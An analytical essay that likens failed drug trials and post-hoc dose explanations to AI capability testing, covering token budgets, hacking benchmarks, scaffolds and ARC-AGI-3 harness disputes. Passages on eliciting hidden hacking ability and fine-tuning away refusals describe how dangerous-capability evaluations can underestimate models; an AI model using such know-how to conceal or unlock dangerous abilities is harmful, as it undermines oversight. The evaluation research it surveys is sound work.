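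A higher dose of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib would probably have been worse for patients. In Phase II, the drug raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, as its developers intended. It reached its target and had the same effects in a Phase III trial with more than 15,000 people, but those taking it were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die.

A capsaicin skin patch relieved nerve pain in most of 12 people with HIV, in a pilot study with no control group. As with aducanumab, one of two similar randomised trials then showed significant relief and the other did not. An FDA committee reviewed both trials in 2012 and found no substantial evidence that the patch worked for this condition.

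FDA picked these examples from a larger pool to show why Phase III trials are useful, so they are not a representative sample. The agency also had an interest in the argument. BioPharma Dive noted that the collection appeared while several critics of FDA's approval standards were rumoured candidates to lead the agency.

### Why explanations after the fact mislead

Researchers can look for a benefit in a failed trial by dividing the patients by dose, age, country, genes or severity, and measuring each group in several ways. Suppose that 100 drugs have failed, and that 10 of them would work at a higher dose. Researchers search each trial for a sign that patients who got more of the drug did better. They find one for 8 of the 10 drugs that would work and, by chance, for 27 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 35 drugs with such a sign, or 23%, would therefore work at a higher dose. These numbers are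 invented, but the percentage will be low whenever few failed drugs would work at a higher dose and signs are easy to find by chance.

In the two higher-dose trials of gantenerumab, the drug appeared to slow decline by 42% among Japanese participants, compared with 9% overall. In Roche's separate randomised trial in Japan, patients on placebo did slightly better than those on the drug (*Japanese participant data from three gantenerumab trials in early Alzheimer's disease*). That trial was small and its estimate very uncertain, so it doesn't refute the subgroup finding, but it doesn't support it either.

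Comparisons between doses can also mislead if the doses patients received were not randomly assigned. Some accounts of ENGAGE report that patients who received at least 14 high doses did about as well as those in EMERGE. But to receive 14 monthly doses, patients had to stay in the trial for about a year without a side effect that ended treatment, and such patients might have declined more slowly even on placebo. Mallinckrodt and colleagues partly avoided this problem by selecting patients who had the opportunity to receive the full dose, whether or not they did. However, these patients had enrolled later, and later patients can differ in unmeasured ways.

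The same caution applies to *Longitudinal clinical outcomes after amyloid clearance in aducanumab phase 3 studies*, which compares patients by whether treatment cleared their amyloid. Clearance happens after the trial begins, so researchers cannot assign it at random. People who start with less amyloid, or who tolerate more doses, may be more likely both to clear it and to decline slowly.

Companies also benefit from a dose explanation, because it gives them a reason to continue with a drug they have already spent heavily on. Biogen funded both of the main aducanumab papers, and most of the people who wrote them were current or former employees. It also had unusual access to its regulator. The documents in the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce's *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022) include minutes of a July 2019 meeting that began a "collaborative workstream" between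 Biogen and FDA, three months before Biogen announced its reversal. None of this shows that the dose explanation is false, but it is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake.

Rescues also get more attention than second failures. *Drug repurposing*, a review published in 2022, presents aducanumab as a nearly abandoned therapy that Biogen revived with new doses. Its literature search ended in April 2020, before the advisers' vote, so it includes the announced rescue but not most of the objections. Anyone collecting examples from such articles would overestimate how often a new dose works.

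### What would confirm a dose explanation

Some explanations found after a failure have turned out to be right, as with fulvestrant and mepolizumab. Lecanemab is another example. It missed its primary endpoint at 12 months in Phase II, but the highest dose looked promising at 18 months. That result was open to doubt because the highest-dose group had unusually few carriers of ApoE ε4. Eisai tested the dose in a new randomised trial, and it worked. If companies had dismissed all such explanations, patients would have lost some useful drugs.

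A company that blames the dose should therefore state, before it collects new data, which dose, patients and endpoint it will use and what result would make it give up. It also needs data showing that the old dose engaged the drug's target too little and that the new one engages it more. The case for a higher dose of solanezumab was weak on this point, because 400 milligrams already bound most of the free amyloid. The company also needs a new randomised trial, preferably one that includes a group on the old dose. Without that group, a success could be due to more suitable patients or a larger sample, as it may have been for zuranolone.

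A new trial separates most of the good drugs from the useless ones. If the 35 drugs with an encouraging sign in the earlier example all go into new trials with 90% power and a 2.5% chance of a false success, about seven of the eight good drugs will succeed, along with fewer than one of the 27 useless ones. The chance that a drug works rises from 23% before the new trial to about 91% after a success. Lilly, Roche and Genentech all paid for this kind of test, so their second failures are more informative than the argument over aducanumab.

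## Test-time compute as the dose in an AI capability test

Retesting an AI model with more test-time compute is far easier than retesting a drug at a higher dose. Roche needed 1,965 people and 27 months to find out whether a higher dose of gantenerumab would work. Researchers can give a model twenty times as many tokens for a few dollars a run, and can keep raising the token budget to see whether the score stops improving.

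McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The researchers all work at or with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their study is the closest AI counterpart of a dose-ranging trial.

### The design of the study

The main experiment covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted five benchmarks:

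- TerminalBench, tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, repairs to real software
- FrontierMath, expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench, medical conversations

The researchers also used earlier AISI results from two hacking benchmarks, which added the other six models. Ten models had tried 71 short challenges, and five had tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

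The first of three changes to the usual test conditions was a larger token budget. Each attempt in the main experiment was allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens, between ten and a thousand times the usual limits. The hacking tasks had budgets of up to 100 million.

Second, they used context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary the model wrote. Without compaction, a run would have ended when it reached that limit, however large its budget.

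Third, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback and five without. With feedback, the software showed whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. Without feedback, the software confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

All the main runs used the same simple scaffold, so the study mostly varies the dose and keeps the rest of the regimen fixed. McFadyen and colleagues did not tailor the scaffold to any benchmark, and they regard their gains as a lower bound on what more test-time compute could achieve.

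### A curve instead of a score

For attempt *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the model ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it never does. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens it has used when it first succeeds. Its score at a budget of *t* tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The cumulative success curve S(t) is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all *N* attempts. HealthBench gives partial credit, so for that benchmark *s*ᵢ is the best score any submission received.

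Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task and succeeds in three of them, after 0.4 million, 2 million and 7 million tokens. Its success rate is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens per attempt, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 1 million tokens would have reported only 20%.

Each dose of a drug needs its own patients, whereas one long run of a model also gives a result for every smaller budget, because the researchers know when the model succeeded. This saves a lot of money, but it assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might have submitted something earlier.

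To judge whether a curve had reached its plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measured its growth over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The growth rate g is the number of percentage points a score gains per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at a cap of 10 million, g is 1.5/0.301, or about 5 points. The researchers counted growth below 1 point as weak, which means the score rose by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

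That threshold is easy to cross on a small benchmark. The study used only 12 FrontierMath tasks, so each model made 60 attempts with feedback and 60 without. A single late success adds 1.7 percentage points to one of those curves, enough for it to count as still rising.

These curves may resemble the Emax model from pharmacology, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. *EdgeBench* (2026) fits a similar bounded curve, called a log-sigmoid, to agents' performance as they spend more time on a task. But fitting such a curve assumes that performance will level off, so a good fit over the tested range is weak evidence about where the plateau lies.

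### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares the score at the usual published budget with the score at the study's cap, averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. Where published tests used a range of budgets, the table uses the highest. The ± figures show the spread around each average, apparently between models. The fourth column, which is not in the paper, shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

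| Benchmark | Usual budget → cap, in tokens | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Curves at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 | Two oldest models level off early, later ones mostly still rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 | Mixed |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 | All six models still rising |
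| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 | Mixed |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 | All six level off within the usual budget |

Scores on TerminalBench and HealthBench both rose very little, but for different reasons. On HealthBench, the researchers raised the budget more than 600-fold and the score hardly moved. On TerminalBench, they raised it by only about 40%, and the score was still climbing when they stopped. A small gain is evidence of a plateau only if the budget increase was large. The 9.2 figure is rough, because TerminalBench limits runs by time and the researchers had to estimate how many tokens a model would use before the deadline.

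The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so some models must have gained much more than others. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points is only about 1.4 of the 12 tasks. Those tasks come from the benchmark's public set, so the newest models may have seen some of them during training.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 ± 12.3 points with feedback and 8.3 ± 7.5 points without it. No model levelled off before the usual budget in either condition, but five of the six had levelled off by 5 million tokens without feedback.

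A flat curve can also mean that the models did not use their full budget. The software ended a run once three or more answers in a row were equivalent. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench (66%). Most models therefore stopped long before using all their tokens, a bit like patients who stop taking a drug partway through a trial. The plateau on HealthBench shows that these models ran out of new answers under this protocol, but another prompt or scaffold might have kept them working productively.

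AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, reports a much larger gain on software tasks, with performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rising by about 25% from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The results differ mainly because they start from different token counts. McFadyen and colleagues start from 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench, so they leave out any gain between 1 million and 7.3 million. On SWE-Bench Pro they start from 16 million, which is above AISI's entire range.

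The 25% may also be a relative increase, such as a rise from 53% to 66%. AISI reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam when the budget is raised to 5 million tokens, apparently from 1 million. If this refers to the same average that the paper reports, it is very unlikely to mean 22 percentage points, because the paper found a gain of only 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens.

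Readers often cannot tell which of these starting points applies to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on the seven benchmarks, and 42 did not give a token limit. A drug trial report that left out the dose would be almost impossible to interpret. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that single scores hide trends relevant to safety and recommends publishing curves of performance against compute.

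### Hacking tasks and the longest jobs

The evidence of underdosing is strongest for hacking. All ten models were still improving on the short challenges at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

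In the same study, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. An Emax curve is also nearly straight on a logarithmic scale between about 20% and 80% of its maximum, so these tests were probably still on the rising part of the curve. Each further gain costs twice as much as the last, but the average run with a cap of 50 million tokens cost only about $10. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,600 per model.

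AISI found that the fewest tokens any model had used to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time skilled people needed for it, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. *Think Fast* (2026) compared models by the longest tasks they could handle and found a slightly steeper relation, with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens for a tenfold increase in human time.

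A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If a model needs 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a person, a limit of 2.5 million tokens will make it fail every task longer than two and a half hours, however capable it is. The Last Ones is a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none of the models AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

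Test-time compute affects the time horizon, a common summary of AI progress. AISI's version is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models available, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

A token budget 20 times as large made these models' horizons six or seven times as long. The horizons would have become about 20 times as long if tokens were the only limit and the number needed grew in proportion to the time a task takes a human. So the small budget hid a lot of capability, but the models also failed some long tasks for other reasons.

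The 14-hour figure is less certain than it sounds. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that two new models had solved nearly all of its longest tasks within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and that horizons could not be calculated reliably without that limit. When a model passes almost every task, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the curve researchers fit to the results.

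### Why newer models gain more

AISI's earlier hacking study found that giving older models more tokens made little difference. Those models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly, so a longer run mostly added cost. Newer models can work productively for longer, so a token budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

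McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement between model generations into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves at least twice, which excludes most lucky successes. *Reliability* is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how few tokens it uses to solve them. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and reliability improved on every one except HealthBench. Newer models used significantly fewer tokens on only four of the six.

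In pharmacological terms, newer models mainly have a higher Emax, while their ED50 changes less consistently. Two models that look similar at a low budget may therefore differ greatly at a high one, which makes a fixed budget particularly misleading for measuring progress. AISI estimates that, among the best models of the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that seemed to double every 80 days at the smaller budget would double every 50 days at the larger one.

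One possible cause is how companies train the models. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that early reasoning models benefited from extra compute only up to roughly the largest amount they had used on a single task in training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task would have done no better in a test with a million tokens than with 100,000. He suggests that some recent models keep improving well past their training limit. Outsiders cannot easily verify this, because companies rarely say how much compute they used per task in training.

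The pattern also has exceptions. On HealthBench, newer models did hardly any better than older ones, even at the largest budget. AISI found newer models did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The study's correlations with release date are based on only six models for each main benchmark, so they may not hold for later models.

### One long run or several short ones

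A tester can use 10 million tokens on one long run (serial compute) or on ten runs of 1 million each (parallel compute). Similarly, Cubist gave dogs the same daily total of daptomycin in one dose or in three.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones, counting a task as solved if any of the runs solved it. The table gives success rates at each benchmark's full budget, and the total budget at which the ten short runs began to do better than the long one.

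| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

The first three benchmarks give the model a computer to work on, and it may need many steps before it has anything to submit. If a tester splits a small budget across ten runs, none gets far enough. The last two benchmarks only require an answer, so starting over loses little work and may lead the model to a different approach. Newer models gained less from short runs. On FrontierMath, three of them did better with one long run even at the full budget.

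*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer runs. It gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a space or making a program run faster. These problems have no known best answer, so the study could track improvement throughout a run.

They compared budgets using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. This gives a simple benchmark for parallel compute. If two equally skilled teams make *n* and *m* independent attempts at a problem, the first team has the best attempt with probability n/(n + m). Its odds are *n* to *m*, so it leads by 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points. Ten times as many independent attempts therefore always give a 400-point lead.

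At first, several agents gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, which means continuing a run was better than starting again. Their gains later shrank, and at the largest budgets every agent was still improving but gained less than it would have from fresh attempts.

On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens into three runs, based on where this reversal happened. The result was 264 points better than a single long run and 355 points better than ten short ones, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The best division will differ between problems, but a tester who tries only one long run can miss capability that the same number of tokens, divided differently, would have revealed.

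The strongest human contestants kept improving for days on similar problems and eventually overtook the agents. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents' progress slowed before they had found all the improvements the problems allowed. When an agent's performance levels off, the limit may be in the agent or its scaffold, and better solutions may still exist.

### Whether feedback and repeated answers inflate the gains

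Part of the measured gain comes from information the testers supplied. A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks in the main experiment. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models rarely correct themselves without an outside signal.

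Whether feedback makes the test unfair depends on the task. Someone breaking into a computer can usually see whether an attack worked, so a hacking test that reports success is fairly realistic. But someone asking a difficult chemistry question has nobody to tell them which of the model's answers is right, so the gain of 8.3 points without feedback is a better guide there than the pooled gain of 11.9.

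Even 8.3 may be too high, because the scoring gives credit if any submission was correct. A user who received a dozen different answers would still have to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. In a small pilot, another language model recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

Repeated attempts can also reward guessing. A model that makes 12 guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, has a 46% chance of at least one success. Searching a failed drug trial for a subgroup that improved carries a similar risk. The researchers reduced the risk of lucky guesses by removing the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But models typically needed 12 or 13 submissions on that test to get most of their gain, so lucky guesses may account for some of it. On FrontierMath,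 where a program checks the answer, they needed only three.

A scoring error can raise a model's score, just as a lucky guess can. A language model graded two of the benchmarks, and the researchers compared its grades with those of two stronger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers but rejected 12% of the correct ones, so it probably made the tested models look slightly worse than they were.

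The HealthBench result is more doubtful. The grader's errors were too high about as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where 0.38 counted as a pass. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but taking the best of several attempts favours the errors that are too high. If each answer deserves 0.20 and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a single attempt has about a 23% chance of passing, and ten attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one pass. The errors tended to cluster on the same questions, so the true inflation is smaller. Even so, noise may account for a good deal of the rise from 50.1% to 78.4% with ten short runs.

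### When longer runs do harm

Compute, like a drug, can be harmful in excess. McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which longer reasoning or longer conversations made models perform worse. Their own curves can't show this, because a model keeps credit for a correct answer even if it later switches to a wrong one. Models often reached a good answer on HealthBench and then made it worse, but on SWE-Bench Pro they kept their correct answers.

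It may be right to ignore this kind of harm in a test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker who has broken into a system keeps that access even if the model would later have tried something worse. But bad final advice can hurt a patient who follows it, so a test of medical usefulness should probably score the last answer.

Longer runs can also waste money after a model has made a fatal mistake or pursued a hopeless idea. In the study with Irregular, the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded) fell as the budget grew, then rose again. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants to use the model economically. A tester trying to rule out a dangerous ability may need to go well past that budget, because the model can still solve the hardest tasks for the first time at larger budgets.

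## Scaffold, tools and fine-tuning as the regimen

A model with a large token budget can still fail because its scaffold discards what the model has learned, or because it lacks a tool for part of the task. McFadyen and colleagues mostly kept the scaffold fixed and varied the budget. Testers can also keep the model fixed and change how they run it, much as Cubist kept daptomycin and changed the dosing schedule.

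### What each change supplies

A better prompt gives a model information about the task or a useful way of working. In 2022, researchers found that language models reason better when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI tests, recounts that the technique was first added to GPT-3 from outside. OpenAI later developed it internally and sold it as part of a new model, o1. A tester who left out the prompt in 2022 could have missed reasoning GPT-3 could do, whereas o1 wrote out its steps without being told to. The foundation expects other good ideas to move from scaffolds into models too.

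Tools let a model do things it does badly or not at all when it can only write text. In one experiment, researchers let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run its own code while it played a maze game with guards and patrols. Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go.

Memory and context management give a model access to its own earlier work. Without them, it may repeat experiments or abandon a plan that is no longer in its context.

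Fine-tuning changes the model itself. It can undo trained refusals or bring out a skill that prompting fails to elicit. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn that testers who leave out enhancements like this may wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They suggest giving testers models without safety training and permission to fine-tune, while the public gets only monitored access.

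But fine-tuning can also teach a skill that wasn't there. In the foundation's 2025 competition, the winning team got a small model to 24% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark, by training it on artificially generated puzzles and training it further during the test. That result shows the model could learn to solve such puzzles, but not that it could solve them before this training.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

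The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple computer games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by trying things. The score depends on which levels a player completes and how many actions each one takes compared with a human baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the player's, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. A model that repeats actions because it forgets what it has tried therefore loses points even on levels it completes.

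ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward only the notes it saves, so it loses its private reasoning, the text it generates before its visible reply.

OpenAI objected to this kind of setup in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise the older messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

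When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games. ARC Prize shows these games only to the companies whose models it tests. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies.

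| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap, in points | Standard cost, in thousands of dollars | Adapter cost, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
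| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

ARC Prize's summary compares 62.7% with 99.9%, the best score on each harness, though the two scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between harnesses ranges from about 36 points at max to about 80 at low. The differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be mostly chance, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

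A larger dose of compute can't explain the improvement, because the Provider Adapter cost less at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

On the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Without private reasoning, the model may have put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which this harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that useful thinking may have moved into private reasoning, which the harness deleted. ARC Prize did not report the effects of kept reasoning and compaction separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

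### Whether 99.9% measures the model

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. It points out that Astra with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points.

ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and it defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

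OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and runs them that way in its own products. On this view, the Standard harness tests a model in a condition it was not trained for and few users will encounter. OpenAI has an interest in the argument, since it sells the service it recommends, but The Next Web agrees that any developer can use these features. The features also contain no information about the games. The people who set the human baseline had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

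François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, rules out harnesses that are custom-made for it or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that comparisons may be less fair when companies use different settings.

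Chollet's rule seems right for deciding what Astra can do, so 99.9% is the better estimate of its capability on these games, and the Standard result of 62.7% is an underestimate. But Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so progress since Sol is better measured by the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The Next Web admits that its earlier coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%.

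The foundation was stricter when it launched the benchmark in March and kept all harness-assisted scores off its official leaderboard. One reason was an experiment with a Duke University harness that let a model run code to search its own history. The harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

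This example doesn't support the conclusion very well. The foundation itself says the harness builders worked with three other games and could not see the rest. So the 97.1% apparently came from a game they had never seen, and the harness carried over to some unfamiliar games but not all.

### Research projects that better scaffolding did not rescue

Better elicitation does not always reverse a failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale.

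The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistics and one software bug. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the conclusions stronger than the evidence supported.

Kirgis and colleagues had already tried several ways to get better work out of the agents:

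- **More reasoning.** In pilot runs without reasoning, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote badly. Extra-high reasoning improved both, but the main failures remained.
- **Instructions to explore.** The pilot agents had settled on an approach too early, so the researchers told the next ones to explore for at least 48 hours before they started writing, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
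- **A redesigned scaffold.** The researchers asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to fix the scaffold using the records of the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes on the strength of single examples, and none seemed to address the basic problems.
- **Criticism.** The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making narrower claims.

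The researchers also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. The Opus agents had finished with more than half their money unspent, so this scaffold restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. It found a more realistic dataset than the Opus agents had used but still produced no new contribution.

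On ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness withheld Astra's earlier reasoning, and Astra did much better once it could use that reasoning. The research agents, by contrast, already had money, time, relevant criticism, and the ability to start again with a fresh copy of the model, but they used them badly, so a simple scaffold fault is a less convincing explanation for their failure.

The study does not rule out under-elicitation. It covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A software bug forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's context, though the two papers had similar faults despite this difference. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. But a similar scaffold was good enough for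 at least one long engineering task, since the same group had earlier used it with an older Claude model to build and release an iPhone app.

### A regimen or a second drug

Trospium, the companion drug that made xanomeline tolerable, probably does little for schizophrenia by itself. The Provider Adapter seems similar, because it cannot play a game without a model and only removes an obstacle to the model's play.

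Other scaffolds are more like a second active drug. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all of the foundation's public games by replaying human moves, to show why scores on those games can mislead. Any model attached to it would get a perfect score, however little it could do by itself.

Researchers can separate the effects of two drugs by testing each alone as well as both together. The EMERGENT-2 trial compared the combination of xanomeline and trospium only with placebo, so it could not show what each drug contributed. AI testers usually cannot run a scaffold without a model, but they can put a weaker model in the same scaffold. If the weaker model does nearly as well, the scaffold probably accounts for most of the performance.

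OpenAI's July experiment is a rough version of this check, because Sol played the public games and Astra played the semi-private ones. Sol reached only 38.3% with kept reasoning and compaction, so those features don't produce a near-perfect score with every model.

We know less about AVO, a scaffold from the chipmaker NVIDIA with a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the model if it gets stuck. NVIDIA reports that Claude Opus 5 with AVO completed every level of the 25 public games and got a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the same model at 30.2% without such a system. NVIDIA warns that the gap between the two scores doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning settings and the test setup also differed.

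A different scaffold, VISTA, also got Opus 5 through all 183 levels, though it took 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624, so the model's success doesn't depend on AVO alone. But AVO's designers borrowed parts of VISTA's interface, so the two results are not fully independent. Running a weaker model in either scaffold would be a better test.

How much this distinction matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing between models needs to know what each would add to the company's scaffold. A tester looking for dangerous abilities has more reason to care about the whole system, because an attacker can add a scaffold too. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation against human attackers if they have better access to the model than the attackers do. They see no clear way yet to justify that claim for harm a model might cause on its own,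 because testers would have to elicit close to the most the model can do with any scaffold.

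## How to tell an inadequate test from an absent effect

Testers can rarely prove that they have elicited everything a model can do, but they can check how far to trust a negative result. After a failed drug trial, researchers can look for evidence that the drug acted on its target, that the trial could have detected a working drug, and that the doses covered a wide enough range. All three checks have counterparts in AI testing. A bad test can pass any one of these checks, so they are more reliable together.

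### Whether the treatment acted

To tell whether a drug trial was an adequate test, researchers check exposure, then binding, then functional effect, known as the three pillars. Testers can read an AI model's transcript in the same order.

| Pillar | In a drug trial | In an AI test | Signs of trouble in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Enough of the drug reaches the right place | The tools work and the budget is sufficient | Crashes, missing software, a run that ends while the model is still advancing |
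| Binding | The drug attaches to its target | The model makes a real attempt at the task | A refusal, misread instructions, giving up early |
| Functional effect | The target changes what it does | The model completes intermediate steps | No progress beyond the opening moves |

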